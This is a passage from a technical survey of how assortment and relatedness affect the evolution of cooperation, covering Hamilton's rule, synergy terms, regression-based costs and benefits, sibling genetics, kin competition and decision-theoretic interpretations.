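Full cooperation is also harder to maintain. Among players who always cooperate, a mutant that always defects fails once r reaches 1/2, but a mutant that defects 10% of the time succeeds until r is about 0.65. Cooperation is safe from all such mutants only once r reaches 2/3.

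These limits of 1/4 and 2/3 come from applying Hamilton's rule to the textbook game, first with a partner that defects and then with one that cooperates. They are correct for small changes in behaviour, while the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 are correct for a complete switch. At r = 1/2, players who always cooperate displace players who always defect, but if players can mix the two strategies, the stable strategy is to cooperate two thirds of the time. The amount of assortment cooperation needs therefore depends on which mutants can arise, even for one set of payoffs.

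In the teamwork game, the thresholds stay at 1/2 and 1/3 when players can mix. Its synergy is positive, so if rare mutants can succeed at all, they do best by cooperating fully among defectors and defecting fully among cooperators.

### Stag hunts and snowdrift games

In a stag hunt, R is greater than T and P is greater than S. Two hunters who cooperate bring down a stag, but one who tries alone goes hungry and would have done better to catch a hare. Cooperation is stable even at r = 0, but it is hard to start. According to *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, selection can favour cooperation in such a game only when partners reliably reciprocate.

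Assortment makes it easier for cooperation to get started. If T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperators must make up more than half of the population to spread at r = 0, but only more than a quarter at r = 0.2. Once r passes 1/3, they can spread even when rare.

The hawk-dove game is also called the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other dug, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. Cooperators can always invade in this game, so only the resistance threshold matters. If T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the stable share of cooperators rises from one third at r = 0 to one half at r = 0.2 and 78% at r = 0.4. Everyone cooperates once r reaches 1/2.

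More cooperation can lower the average payoff. Bruner (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, argues that greater assortment can stabilise inefficient outcomes that were previously unattainable. For example, mixed pairs earn much more than matched ones in a game with T = 5, S = 4, R = 1 and P = 0, which is not a Prisoner's Dilemma because S is greater than P. Under random pairing, the population settles at half cooperators and averages 2.5. Once r reaches 0.8, everyone cooperates and the average falls to 1 because no mixed pairs remain.

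### When players choose their partners

So far, r has been a constant. Izquierdo and colleagues report that Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza regarded this as a model of structural assortment, in which different types have different surroundings, for example because offspring stay close to their parents. In the same paper, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza also modeled selective assortment, in which a player looks at k randomly chosen candidates and picks one of its own type if there is one, or one of the others if not.

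A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability x^k. The difference between these probabilities takes the place of r. With two candidates it is 2x(1 − x), which is 1/2 when the types are equally common but approaches zero as either becomes rare. A rare cooperator seldom finds another cooperator among its candidates. A rare defector also seldom finds its own type, but it benefits because it pairs with a cooperator and gets T.

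Choosing partners therefore does not change whether either strategy can invade the other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rare cooperators still get less than defectors, and defectors can still invade a population of cooperators. Izquierdo and colleagues emphasise that this holds even when players can choose from a very large number of candidates.

Choice can still support a great deal of cooperation between those extremes. In the textbook game, setting the average payoffs equal gives

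3(1 − x)^k + 4x^k = 2.

With two candidates, this has solutions at about 23% and 63% cooperators. Cooperation dies out if it starts below 23% and settles at 63% if it starts anywhere above that. With ten candidates, the solutions are about 4% and 93%, but the first few cooperators would still need some other way to reach 4%. A constant r above 1/3 lets cooperators spread even when they are rare, because it keeps pairing them with each other.

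## From 1985: Hamilton's rule when payoffs do not add up

Hamilton's rule uses three numbers, r, b and c, but a game with synergy has a fourth, d. The Grafen matrix can easily include d, but kin selection theorists wanted a rule closer to Hamilton's original, in which each effect on fitness is multiplied by a measure of how alike the partners are. The evolutionary biologist David Queller proposed two such rules, one in 1985 and one in 1992. Both always give the same prediction about whether cooperation will spread, but biologists still disagree about which one describes the reasons.

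### Queller's synergy term

In a 1984 game-theory paper, *Kin selection and frequency dependence*, Queller separated two influences on a gene for helping, Hamilton's inclusive fitness effect and synergy. In *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour*, Queller (1985) corrected Hamilton's rule for synergy with "coefficients of synergism", which do for synergy what r does for ordinary benefits.

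Grafen's pairing rule shows what such a coefficient is. In a game with synergy, the average payoffs under that rule are

cooperators: −c + (b + d)[r + (1 − r)x]

defectors: b(1 − r)x

and the cooperators' advantage is

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x].

Defectors also receive b, so b is multiplied by r, the difference between a cooperator's chance of receiving it and a defector's. Only cooperators receive d, so d is multiplied by a cooperator's full chance of meeting another cooperator, r + (1 − r)x. This chance is the coefficient of synergism, which grows as cooperators become more common.

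For the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma (b = 4, c = 1, d = −1), cooperation therefore spreads when r is greater than (1 + x)/(3 + x). As cooperators become more common, this threshold rises from 1/3 (the invasion threshold) to 1/2 (the resistance threshold). It is 3/7 when cooperators are half the population. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* plots the changing threshold for the same payoffs.

When r is 0, the synergy term is still dx, so strangers who meet at random can also gain or lose by acting together. Queller therefore considered synergy distinct from kin selection, and thought Hamilton's rule was basically correct for kin selection itself.

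One extra term is enough for any game between two players with two strategies, because b, c and d describe all such games. Other kinds of behaviour might need more. Frank points out that many characteristics could be associated with altruism and also affect fitness, such as a pair's tendency to coordinate on a joint task. Each would add its own term, so Hamilton's rule would "fail" in as many ways as there are such characteristics.

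### Costs and benefits as regression slopes

Grafen's commentary "Hamilton's rule OK" accompanied Queller's 1985 paper in *Nature*. It was the first of several papers to reject the separate term, according to van Veelen in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025). Queller's second proposal, in *A general model for kin selection* (1992), keeps Hamilton's three-part form but redefines cost and benefit as regression slopes, which relatedness already was.

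If each cooperator scores 1 and each defector scores 0, relatedness is the slope of the straight line that best fits partners' scores plotted against players' own. In symbols,

r = Cov(partner's type, own type) / Var(own type),

where the covariance measures how far the two scores vary together and the variance measures how far one score varies.

The general rule uses the same method for fitness. It fits the equation

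offspring = baseline − C × (own type) + B × (partner's type) + residual

to the whole population, choosing the baseline, B and C that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. C is the cost that goes with being a cooperator when the partner's type is held fixed. B is the benefit that goes with having a cooperating partner when the player's own type is held fixed. Cooperation increases if and only if rB > C.

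This is exact even when a straight line fits badly. George Price showed in 1970 that the covariance between carrying a gene and number of offspring determines whether selection makes the gene more or less common. The residuals from a least-squares fit have no covariance with a player's own type, so ignoring them cannot change the direction of selection.

Okasha and Martens worked out B and C for the synergy game, following a 2011 paper by Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild:

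C = c − dm

B = b + dm

where m = [r + x(1 − r)] / (1 + r).

The fitted equation has no term for joint cooperation, so the effect of d ends up in the other two slopes, in equal amounts. In rB − C, the quantity dm then appears once from C and r times from B. Together these make (1 + r)dm, and the 1 + r cancels:

rB − C = (rb − c) + d[r + x(1 − r)].

This is the same expression as before. For the textbook game with r = 0.4, it gives the following values.

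| Fraction of cooperators, x | B | C | rB | rB − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| 1/3 | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.34 |

Cooperation increases when 10% of the population cooperates and decreases when 90% does, although the payoffs and r are the same in every row. Queller's 1985 rule accounts for this with fixed payoffs and a changing weight on d, which rises from 0.46 to 0.94. In the 1992 rule, the cost and benefit change instead.

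### Prediction and causes

The argument over the general rule became heated after Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published a strongly worded critique of kin selection in *Nature* in 2010. Birch and Okasha (2015) recount that 137 biologists signed a rebuttal in 2011. The rebuttal claimed that inclusive fitness is as general as the theory of natural selection. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, replied that this claim depends on the regression method, which in their view neither predicts nor explains anything.

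To calculate B and C, a biologist must already know how many offspring each individual had, and those numbers also show whether the gene became more common. The sign of rB − C therefore adds no new information, and it does not carry over to new conditions. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment on *E. coli* bacteria that cooperate to resist an antibiotic. The researchers concluded that measuring B, C and r did not let them predict the effect of changing the population's structure or the bacteria's biochemistry. We can predict the outcomes in the table above only because we know the payoffs and the pairing rule in advance.

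Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, answer that biologists make predictions with the simpler version of Hamilton's rule, in which b and c are fixed. This version lets them reason about how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved or how common they are. Levin and Grafen accept that synergy removes this advantage, because the gene's frequency then matters.

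The approximation gets worse as d moves further from zero. With b = 4 and c = 1, the simple rule always gives a threshold of 1/4. The true thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2 if d is −1, but about 0.26 and 0.28 if d is −0.1. Levin and Grafen think effects on the number of young may often add up, while effects on survival are more likely to multiply. Their defence of the rule's usefulness doesn't support the claim that it is fully general, because the useful version has fixed costs and benefits and the general version doesn't.

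The other criticism is that the regression method treats correlation as causation. Allen and colleagues imagine a "jealous" animal that attacks successful neighbours. An attack reduces the victim's offspring from 5 to 4 and the attacker's from 1 to 0. Victims still have more offspring than average, so having a jealous partner correlates with high fitness, and the regression classifies the attack as costly cooperation. They also imagine a "nurse" that gives up half an offspring to raise an unsuccessful neighbour's expected number from 0 to one half. Because nurses have unsuccessful partners, the regression classifies their help as spite.

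Defenders of the general rule reply that they are not trying to infer causes from data. Gardner, West and Wild deny that a theorist who writes out covariances must be "performing the equivalent of a statistical analysis", and François Rousset made a similar point in 2015. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper, who quotes both, accepts B and C as descriptions of a population but objects when biologists call them a benefit and a cost, because those words imply causation. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, also considers it debatable what, if anything, such an abstract rule explains.

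Players in Grafen's model do not seek out partners with high or low fitness, so the jealous animal and the nurse have no counterpart in it. But C still differs from the effect of cooperating. In the textbook game, if we switch a randomly chosen player from defecting to cooperating and keep its partner's move the same, its payoff falls by 1 + x on average. With r = 0.4, this drop is 1.10 at x = 0.1, where C is 1.33, and 1.90 at x = 0.9, where C is 1.67. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found the same kind of mismatch between the regression cost and the result of a hypothetical experiment. They explored whether the geneticist R. A. Fisher's concept of the average effect of a gene substitution could restore a causal meaning.

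### Choosing between exact rules

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who has long criticised how biologists use Hamilton's rule, accepts that the general rule always gets the direction of selection right. The objection in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* is that many other rules do too. The simplest is a regression of offspring number on a player's own type alone. Its slope is the difference in average offspring number between cooperators and defectors, which in the textbook game with r = 0.4 is 0.14 at x = 0.1 and −0.34 at x = 0.9. The slope always has the correct sign, but no biologist would use this rule to explain helping, because it leaves out the partner.

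Hamilton's rule adds the partner's type to the regression, and Queller's 1985 rule adds the product of the two types. Van Veelen recommends the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, which is Hamilton's rule for the donation game and Queller's 1985 rule for games with synergy. If B and C change with x, the regression is missing a term.

Van Veelen illustrates the danger with artificial data on a trait that affects only its bearer. In the simulation, fitness rose with the square of the trait, which had no linear effect. Fitting a straight line to 27,500 simulated parents still gave a linear effect of 0.98. Adding a squared term brought the estimate down to 0.04, close to the true value of 0, but the equation for the gene's change was exact with both fits.

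The full version of van Veelen's rule allows any number of terms, each with its own benefit and its own relatedness:

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ + … > c.

The subscripts give the powers of the player's own score and the partner's score. In the synergy game, b₀₁ is b and b₁₁ is d. Pure cooperators score 1 and pure defectors score 0, and raising either number to a higher power leaves it unchanged, so the two terms shown are enough for Grafen's model. Higher powers matter for traits that vary by degree, such as help that does the most good in moderate amounts.

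The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' comments alongside the paper. One reviewer defended what they called the majority view, that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact, and saw no point in improving the fit of a result that is "already exactly correct". Van Veelen agreed that the rule is exact, but replied that exactness can't single out one rule from many. A second reviewer agreed with van Veelen. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomed the new framework but applied the 2013 objection to it as well. The framework also starts from a known change in the population, so it describes selection without predicting the outcome.

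Tudge, Brede and colleagues (2014), in *Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games*, had defended the rule differently, by showing that any symmetric game can be transformed into an additive one. This answers the complaint that Hamilton's rule covers only a tiny class of games, but it doesn't remove the dependence on x. If r is fixed, an additive game with fixed payoffs favours the same strategy at every x, so no single additive game can match the textbook game at r = 0.4.

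How the benefit b and cost c are defined also affects what an experiment can test. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, observes that no data could violate the rule if b and c are defined by regression. Studies that estimated them this way and then checked whether rb exceeded c were therefore not testing the rule. The rule can fail if b and c are counterfactual, meaning the differences that a player's own choice would make to its partner and to itself.

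Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, gives an example with T = 3, R = 2.5, P = 1, S = 0 and r = 0.22. Defectors can invade a population of cooperators in this game whenever r is below 1/4, so they can invade here. A player that defects against a cooperator gains 0.5 and reduces its partner's payoff by 2.5. Using these two effects in Hamilton's rule wrongly predicts that cooperation is safe, because 0.22 × 2.5 = 0.55, which is more than 0.5. The prediction is wrong because the effects do not add up when both players defect. Each gets 1, not 2.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.5. The regression gives B = 2.41 and C = 0.59, so rB is less than C, which correctly predicts that defectors can invade.

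Van Veelen wants experimenters to find out how fitness depends on both partners' behaviour and then choose the rule that fits. A reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate so many quantities, and pointed out that most field biologists test the simpler idea that cooperation is more common where relatedness is higher. Van Veelen agreed that the dispute has little effect on such comparisons.

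### Groups of three or more

All these rules for pairs use a single r to describe who meets whom. A single r is also enough in larger groups if each cooperator has the same effect however many others cooperate. Van Veelen proved in 2009 that Hamilton's rule then correctly gives the direction of selection for groups of any size. *The replicator dynamics with n players and population structure* (2011) extends the analysis to the speed of selection, which also depends on rb − c in such games.

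If the effects don't add up, r may not be enough to determine whether cooperators do better than defectors. Van Veelen uses a three-player stag hunt in which a cooperator gets 1 if all three players cooperate and −1 otherwise, and a defector always gets 0. Cooperators therefore do better on average only if more than half of them are in groups where everyone cooperates.

Two populations can have the same x and r and still differ in this respect. The next table shows how many of every six groups are of each kind.

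| Cooperators in the group | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

In both populations, half of the players cooperate. On average, two thirds of a cooperator's partners and one third of a defector's partners cooperate, so r is 1/3. But in population A, six of every nine cooperators are in fully cooperative groups, the average payoff to cooperators is 1/3, and cooperation spreads. In population B, only three of every nine are in such groups, the average payoff to cooperators is −1/3, and cooperation declines.

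This can't happen with pairs, because x and r together fix how many pairs of each kind there are. To extend Grafen's rule to groups of three, a modeller must also specify a third number, how often both of a player's partners share its strategy. Larger groups need more numbers. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) notes that correlations among three are generally much more tedious to calculate than correlations between two.

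Larger groups also allow more kinds of synergy. A second hunter may help the first a lot, while a third adds little. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) points out that a two-player game has to combine such positive and negative synergies in a single number. With three or more players, relatedness and synergy together can produce patterns of selection that synergy among unrelated players cannot. *Extraordinary siblings* analyses a helping game among three siblings in which joint action gives an effective r above the usual 1/2. In one version the effective r depends on how common the strategy is, so this enforced help works best once it has spread.

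A single r is still enough under some conditions. Taylor (2016), in *Hamilton's rule in finite populations and synergistic interactions*, found that ordinary relatedness suffices in certain finite populations if new genetic variation rarely enters them. Small mutations can also make one r sufficient, as they did in Grafen's hawk-dove game. Van Veelen argued that r would still not be enough in the three-player stag hunt, even with small mutations. But if players cooperate with some probability and a mutant's probability differs by a small amount δ, the extra effect of having two mutant partners at once is proportional to δ², which is negligible compared with the partners' separate effects. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* accordingly reports that a single coefficient is enough for any number of players when strategies differ only slightly. The extra measures of assortment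 matter most when a mutation turns a defector into a full cooperator in one step.

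## From the 1990s: where assortment comes from and whether r stays constant

Grafen's pairing rule does not explain why like meets like, and it keeps r the same whether cooperators are rare or common. Families, limited dispersal and partner choice can all bring similar players together, but r does not always stay constant when they do.

### Siblings and a rare gene

If mothers reproduce asexually, two sisters carry the same genes unless one has a new mutation, so r is 1. In *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, the economist Bergstrom (1993) worked out what happens to r under sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents.

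Most animals are diploid, which means that they have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Let a be the normal version of a gene and A a new mutant version. Suppose that A is dominant, so that an animal with just one copy of it uses the mutant strategy. While A is rare, almost every carrier has one copy (Aa) and mates with an animal that has none (aa). Each of their young then has an even chance of inheriting A, so a young carrier has a carrier sibling half the time and a normal sibling half the time. If the mutants use strategy I and the normal animals use strategy J, a carrier's average payoff is

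½E(I, I) + ½E(I, J).

This is the payoff from Grafen's rule with r = 1/2. Normal animals almost always have normal siblings and get E(J, J), so the mutant spreads if its carriers' average payoff is higher than E(J, J).

If siblings share a mother but not always a father, r is lower. Let s be the chance that two siblings have the same father. Half of all carriers inherited A from their mother, and each of their siblings has it with probability 1/2. The other half inherited it from their father, and each of their siblings has it with probability s/2. Bergstrom therefore gets r = 1/4 + s/4, which is 1/2 under monogamy and 1/4 if no two siblings share a father. This r is an average over genes from both parents, and the two sets of genes can conflict because some genes act differently depending on which parent they came from. If siblings never share a father, r is 1/2 for a gene from the mother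 and 0 for a gene from the father.

A recessive mutant affects behaviour only in animals with two copies (AA). While it is rare, nearly all such animals have two Aa parents. Bergstrom counted the copies of A in these families, leaving out sibling pairs in which neither animal is AA, and found that a copy's average payoff is

(1/5)E(I, I) + (3/5)E(I, J) + (1/5)E(J, I).

The last term comes from copies hidden in Aa animals, which behave normally but have a sibling that uses the mutant strategy. In the donation game, these Aa animals receive help without giving any. The total for a gene for cooperation is (2b − 4c)/5, so it spreads when b > 2c, just as a dominant gene would. With synergy, a recessive gene for cooperation can invade if b + d/2 > 2c, while a dominant one can invade if b + d > 2c.

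### Siblings in a mixed population

A gene that spreads when rare may lose its advantage as it becomes common. Grafen's equation describes the whole process using only x, the fraction of cooperators. That works if cooperators have cooperating young and defectors have defecting young, but sexual diploids do not always breed true. If cooperation is recessive, two defectors that each carry one hidden copy of the gene can produce a cooperator. Two populations with the same x can have different numbers of hidden copies, so x can change differently in each.

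The geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built some of the first models to track genes explicitly. As Bergstrom recounts, they found that the inclusive-fitness matrix correctly identifies the stable uniform populations when payoffs are additive, but not when they are multiplicative. Even with additive payoffs, it does not correctly identify stable mixtures.

Garay and colleagues derived conditions for siblings in any game with two strategies, not just the donation game. They considered dominant, recessive and intermediate cooperation, where intermediate means that animals with one copy of the cooperation allele cooperate half the time. Their conditions, in terms of b, c and d, are as follows.

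| Cooperation is | Rare cooperators invade if | Common cooperators keep defectors out if |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | b + d > 2c | b + 2.5d > 2c |
| Recessive | b + 0.5d > 2c | b + 2d > 2c |
| Intermediate | b + 0.5d > 2c | b + 2.5d > 2c |
| Grafen's rule, r = 1/2 | b + d > 2c | b + 2d > 2c |

Without synergy, every condition becomes b > 2c. With synergy, Grafen's rule for pure strategies matches the dominant case for invasion and the recessive case for resistance, because the rare gene is dominant in both. But if one version of a gene is dominant, its rival is recessive, so no single pattern of inheritance matches Grafen's rule in both columns. Grafen's rule gives the intermediate row for a rare mutant that changes its probability of cooperating by one half.

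These differences can change the outcome. The textbook Prisoner's Dilemma puts full siblings exactly on the resistance threshold, so this example lowers T from 5 to 4.9. Grafen's rule with r = 1/2 then predicts that cooperation takes over. A population of cooperators resists defectors if cooperation is recessive, but if cooperation is dominant or intermediate, defectors can invade and the two types coexist.

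Garay and colleagues found no game in which one pattern of inheritance leads to coexistence and another to two stable states. This is because d has more weight in the right-hand column in every row of the table, so coexistence requires negative synergy and two stable states require positive synergy.

They also found that full cooperation is never stable if a mixed pair of siblings earns more in total than two cooperators do (T + S > 2R). The reverse condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a donation game with b between c and 2c, a pair earns most when both siblings cooperate, but defection still takes over.

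In one of their examples, the payoffs are chances of survival, with T = 0.8, R = 0.4, P = 0.2 and S = 0.1, and cooperation is recessive. Grafen's rule predicts a stable mixture with one third cooperators, in which both types survive 30% of the time. In the genetic model, the population instead settles at about 25% cooperators, and about 26% of young cooperators survive, compared with 31% of young defectors. Cooperation still persists because 56% of the population are defectors who carry a hidden copy of the cooperation gene, and they keep producing cooperators.

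### An index that can change with x

Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, introduced a measure that doesn't have to stay constant. Let p(x) be the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and q(x) the chance that a defector meets one. The index of assortativity is the difference between them:

a(x) = p(x) − q(x).

Under Grafen's rule, a(x) equals r at every x. This idea is older than evolutionary game theory. In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright measured assortative mating by the correlation between mates. According to Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman later pointed out that a correlation of m is equivalent to pairing a fraction m of the population with their own type and the rest at random.

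If every player has one partner, mixed pairs must balance, so x[1 − p(x)] = (1 − x)q(x). As Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out, this gives

p(x) = a(x) + [1 − a(x)]x

q(x) = [1 − a(x)]x.

These are Grafen's probabilities with a(x) in place of r. His payoff formulas therefore hold at any x, but the transformed matrix may have to change with x. In the donation game, the cooperators' advantage is a(x)b − c. Rare cooperators invade if a(x) is above c/b near x = 0, and common cooperators keep defectors out if a(x) is above c/b near x = 1.

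The index is constant in some families, such as those where each child copies the behaviour of one randomly chosen parent and parents do not pair up by type. Two siblings then copy the same parent half the time and two unrelated people otherwise, so a(x) is 1/2 at every x. If each child copies a parent only 80% of the time and a random stranger otherwise, both siblings copy a parent 64% of the time, and the index is 0.32 at every x.

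The index does vary for diploid siblings, even though they share half their genes on average. If cooperation is recessive and rare, a cooperator usually has two Aa parents, so its sibling cooperates only a quarter of the time and the index is close to 1/4. If nearly everyone cooperates, a rare defector usually has one Aa parent and one cooperating parent, so its sibling defects half the time and the index is close to 1/2. In the donation game, Hamilton's rule still holds with r = 1/2 at every frequency, because it counts the hidden copies that benefit from a sibling's help.

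### Choosing partners by their labels

Everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma would rather be paired with a cooperator. If players could recognise one another's strategies perfectly, cooperators would pair up and leave the defectors to each other, and a(x) would be 1. Bergstrom considered a less reliable clue, such as a reputation or a test result, which labels each player as a cooperator or a defector. Players labelled as cooperators accept only one another, so those labelled as defectors have to pair with each other.

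Suppose a fraction α of the cooperators and a fraction β of the defectors have the correct label. The index is then

a(x) = (α + β − 1)(F − G),

where F and G are the proportions of true cooperators among players with the cooperator and defector labels. The next table shows the results when 80% of the labels are correct for each type, in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Index | Cooperators' advantage |
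|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| 10% | 25% | 8% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 68% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 92% | 75% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 99% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 0.02 | −0.91 |

The labels make the most difference when cooperators are neither rare nor very common. When cooperators are rare, most players with the cooperator label are really defectors, and when they are very common, so many cooperators are mislabelled that even a correctly labelled defector usually meets one of them. The index exceeds the required 1/4 when cooperators make up between 18% and 82% of the population. Cooperation dies out if it starts below that range, and the population settles at 82% cooperators if it starts above 18%. If labels are right 75% of the time or less, cooperation always dies out in this game.

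Sobkowicz pointed out that players know their own strategy even if their label is wrong. In his version, cooperators refuse any partner labelled as a defector. Some mislabelled cooperators then have no partner, but so do correctly labelled defectors in a population of cooperators. With the same numbers and almost everyone cooperating, 80% of cooperators find a partner, so cooperators average 2.4. Cooperators accept only the 20% of defectors with the wrong label, so defectors average 0.8. Full cooperation is now stable, though a few cooperators still cannot invade a population of defectors.

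Labels can also lose their value through selection. If the visible label and the strategy are inherited separately, defectors that carry the cooperator label find better partners than other defectors. In the stable mixture of 82% cooperators, defectors labelled as cooperators meet a cooperator 95% of the time, compared with 53% for correctly labelled defectors. Mimics therefore spread among the defectors, and β falls. If β drops to 0.2 while α is still 0.8, both types are equally likely to have the cooperator label, and the index is zero.

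In Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's model of selective assortment, players look for their own type among several candidates. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that the model counts only the payoff of the player who chooses. Defectors need not choose cooperators as often as cooperators choose defectors. With two candidates and 90% cooperators, defectors choose cooperators nine times as often in total as the reverse. Replacing r with a(x) in Grafen's probabilities is not enough to reproduce this imbalance.

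### Staying close to home

Animals can also meet their own type without recognising it. If young animals settle near their parents, neighbours tend to share ancestors and strategies. People who copy their neighbours also end up sharing strategies with them.

Bergstrom describes a model of farmers who live around a lake and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their two neighbours. Each son adopts the most successful strategy he sees among his father and the neighbours. An arrangement can last if cooperators are in runs of at least three and defectors in runs of at least two.

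The index in such a model depends on more than x. Suppose runs of three cooperators alternate with runs of two defectors. Two thirds of the cooperators' neighbours cooperate, as do half of the defectors' neighbours, so the index is 1/6. If runs of 30 cooperators alternate with runs of 20 defectors, the population still has 60% cooperators, but the index is 0.92. Knowing how many cooperators there are is not enough to predict who meets whom, because their arrangement also matters. (Models of games on networks follow these arrangements directly.)

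### When relatives compete

The main objection to limited dispersal as a source of cooperation is that relatives who stay together also compete for the same food, territory or breeding places. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that this competition can exactly cancel the benefit of helping relatives.

A simple version of the calculation has many patches, each with the same number of breeders, which reproduce asexually and then die. A fraction h of the young stay on their home patch and the rest move to random patches. The young on each patch then compete for its breeding places. A helper gives up c young so that the other breeders on its patch have b more in total. Its relatedness to them is r.

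Hamilton's rule gives a gain of rb − c, but helping also adds b − c young to the patch. A fraction h of them stay there, and a fraction h of the competitors they displace were born there too, so they displace h²(b − c) young from the same patch. If the parents of those displaced young have an average relatedness of r₀ to the helper, counting the helper itself, the loss to the helper's gene is h²r₀(b − c).

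The same quantities determine r. Two breeders on a patch are related only if both were born there, which has probability h². Their parents were then two random picks from the previous breeders, possibly the same one twice, and so had an average relatedness of r₀. This means that r = h²r₀, and the net effect of helping is

rb − c − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r).

The benefit b cancels out. With two breeders per patch and 90% of the young staying at home, r is 0.68. In a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule gives a gain of 1.72, but competition subtracts 2.04, so the gene for helping declines. When fewer young disperse, neighbours are more closely related but also compete more with each other.

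If the helper receives an equal share of the benefit, helping spreads when that share alone exceeds c. This condition doesn't depend on dispersal either. *Kin selection of time travel* describes Taylor's result in general terms, saying that the favoured level of altruism is completely independent of the dispersal rate.

David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin reached a similar conclusion from computer simulations in the same year. Limited dispersal made neighbours highly related, but patches of altruists could not send their extra offspring elsewhere, and selfish neighbours easily invaded them.

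Grafen's model avoids the problem by assumption. The pairing rule determines who plays with whom, but the replicator equation compares each strategy with the whole population, so players do not compete more with their partners than with anyone else. If they do, r is too high a value to use. Suppose that the competitors whom extra offspring displace have a relatedness of k to the helper. The condition for helping becomes rb − c > k(b − c), which is Hamilton's rule with r replaced by

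(r − k)/(1 − k).

For full siblings whose competitors are related to them by 1/4, this is 1/3, so b must be more than three times c instead of twice. If competitors are as closely related as partners, the value is zero.

### Playing locally and competing globally

The cancellation doesn't occur if relatives interact while they are together and then disperse widely before they compete. For example, siblings may help each other in the nest and later look for breeding places across the whole population. Their extra offspring then displace random members of the population, and k is close to zero.

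Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964 also has a mixing stage. Two mice settle in each haystack, and their descendants live there until harvest. All the mice then mix, and random pairs of survivors settle in the next year's haystacks. As Bergstrom presents the model, two timid founders leave 1 + K times as many descendants as two aggressive founders. If the founders differ, the aggressive mouse's descendants eliminate the timid mouse's and grow to the same number as in an all-aggressive haystack.

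Mixing is not enough by itself. If K is less than 1, the founders are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and timid mice die out because founders meet at random. If K is 2, the founders are in a stag hunt, and timid mice take over if they start as more than half of the population. Assortment among the founders would also help timid mice. With K = 0.5, Grafen's rule gives a resistance threshold of 1/2 and an invasion threshold of 2/3, so timid mice could spread when rare if r exceeded 2/3.

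A less complete form of dispersal can also reduce competition between relatives. Taylor assumed that young animals are equally likely to leave a crowded patch and an empty one. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* shows that limited dispersal favours altruism if animals are more likely to leave crowded patches, and inhibits it if they are less likely to. Helpers make their own patch more crowded, so in the first case more of the extra young leave and compete elsewhere. When dispersal can evolve in response to crowding in the model, selection favours leaving crowded patches, and the extra competition that altruism creates among relatives disappears completely.

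## From 1994: what assorted players appear to maximise

The players in Grafen's model inherit their strategies rather than choosing them. Hamilton still found it useful to describe the results of selection as if animals had a goal, and field biologists often predict behaviour by working out what would best serve that goal. If r is constant, theorists can make this idea exact by finding the quantity that a rational player would have to maximise to behave as selection makes assorted players behave.

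### Two ways to average a payoff

Decision theorists rate an act by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, the probability of each state of the world is the same whatever the agent does. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), each probability is conditional on the act, so an act can count as evidence about the state of the world.

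Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Jeffrey's decision theory is the right framework for evolutionary games with correlated pairing. Under random pairing, everyone has the same chance of meeting a cooperator, and a strategy's average payoff has the same form as Savage's expected utility. Under assortment, that chance depends on the player's own strategy, so the average has Jeffrey's form. The next table gives both averages for the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, with r = 0.6 and half the population cooperating.

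| | Savage's average | Jeffrey's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Defectors | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

Skyrms identifies the last column with the correction for relatedness in Hamilton's theory. For each strategy, the correction is the increase in a player's chance of meeting its own type due to assortment (here from 0.5 to 0.8), multiplied by how much more the player gets from its own type than from the other type (3 for cooperators and −4 for defectors).

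Adding r times the partner's whole payoff gives the wrong result because it ignores this difference in payoffs. In Skyrms's clone example, a rare defector gets 2 with another defector instead of the 7 it would get with a random partner, so its correction is −5.

In the donation game, the two corrections together always favour cooperators by rb, so Skyrms obtains Hamilton's rule directly from Jeffrey's formula.

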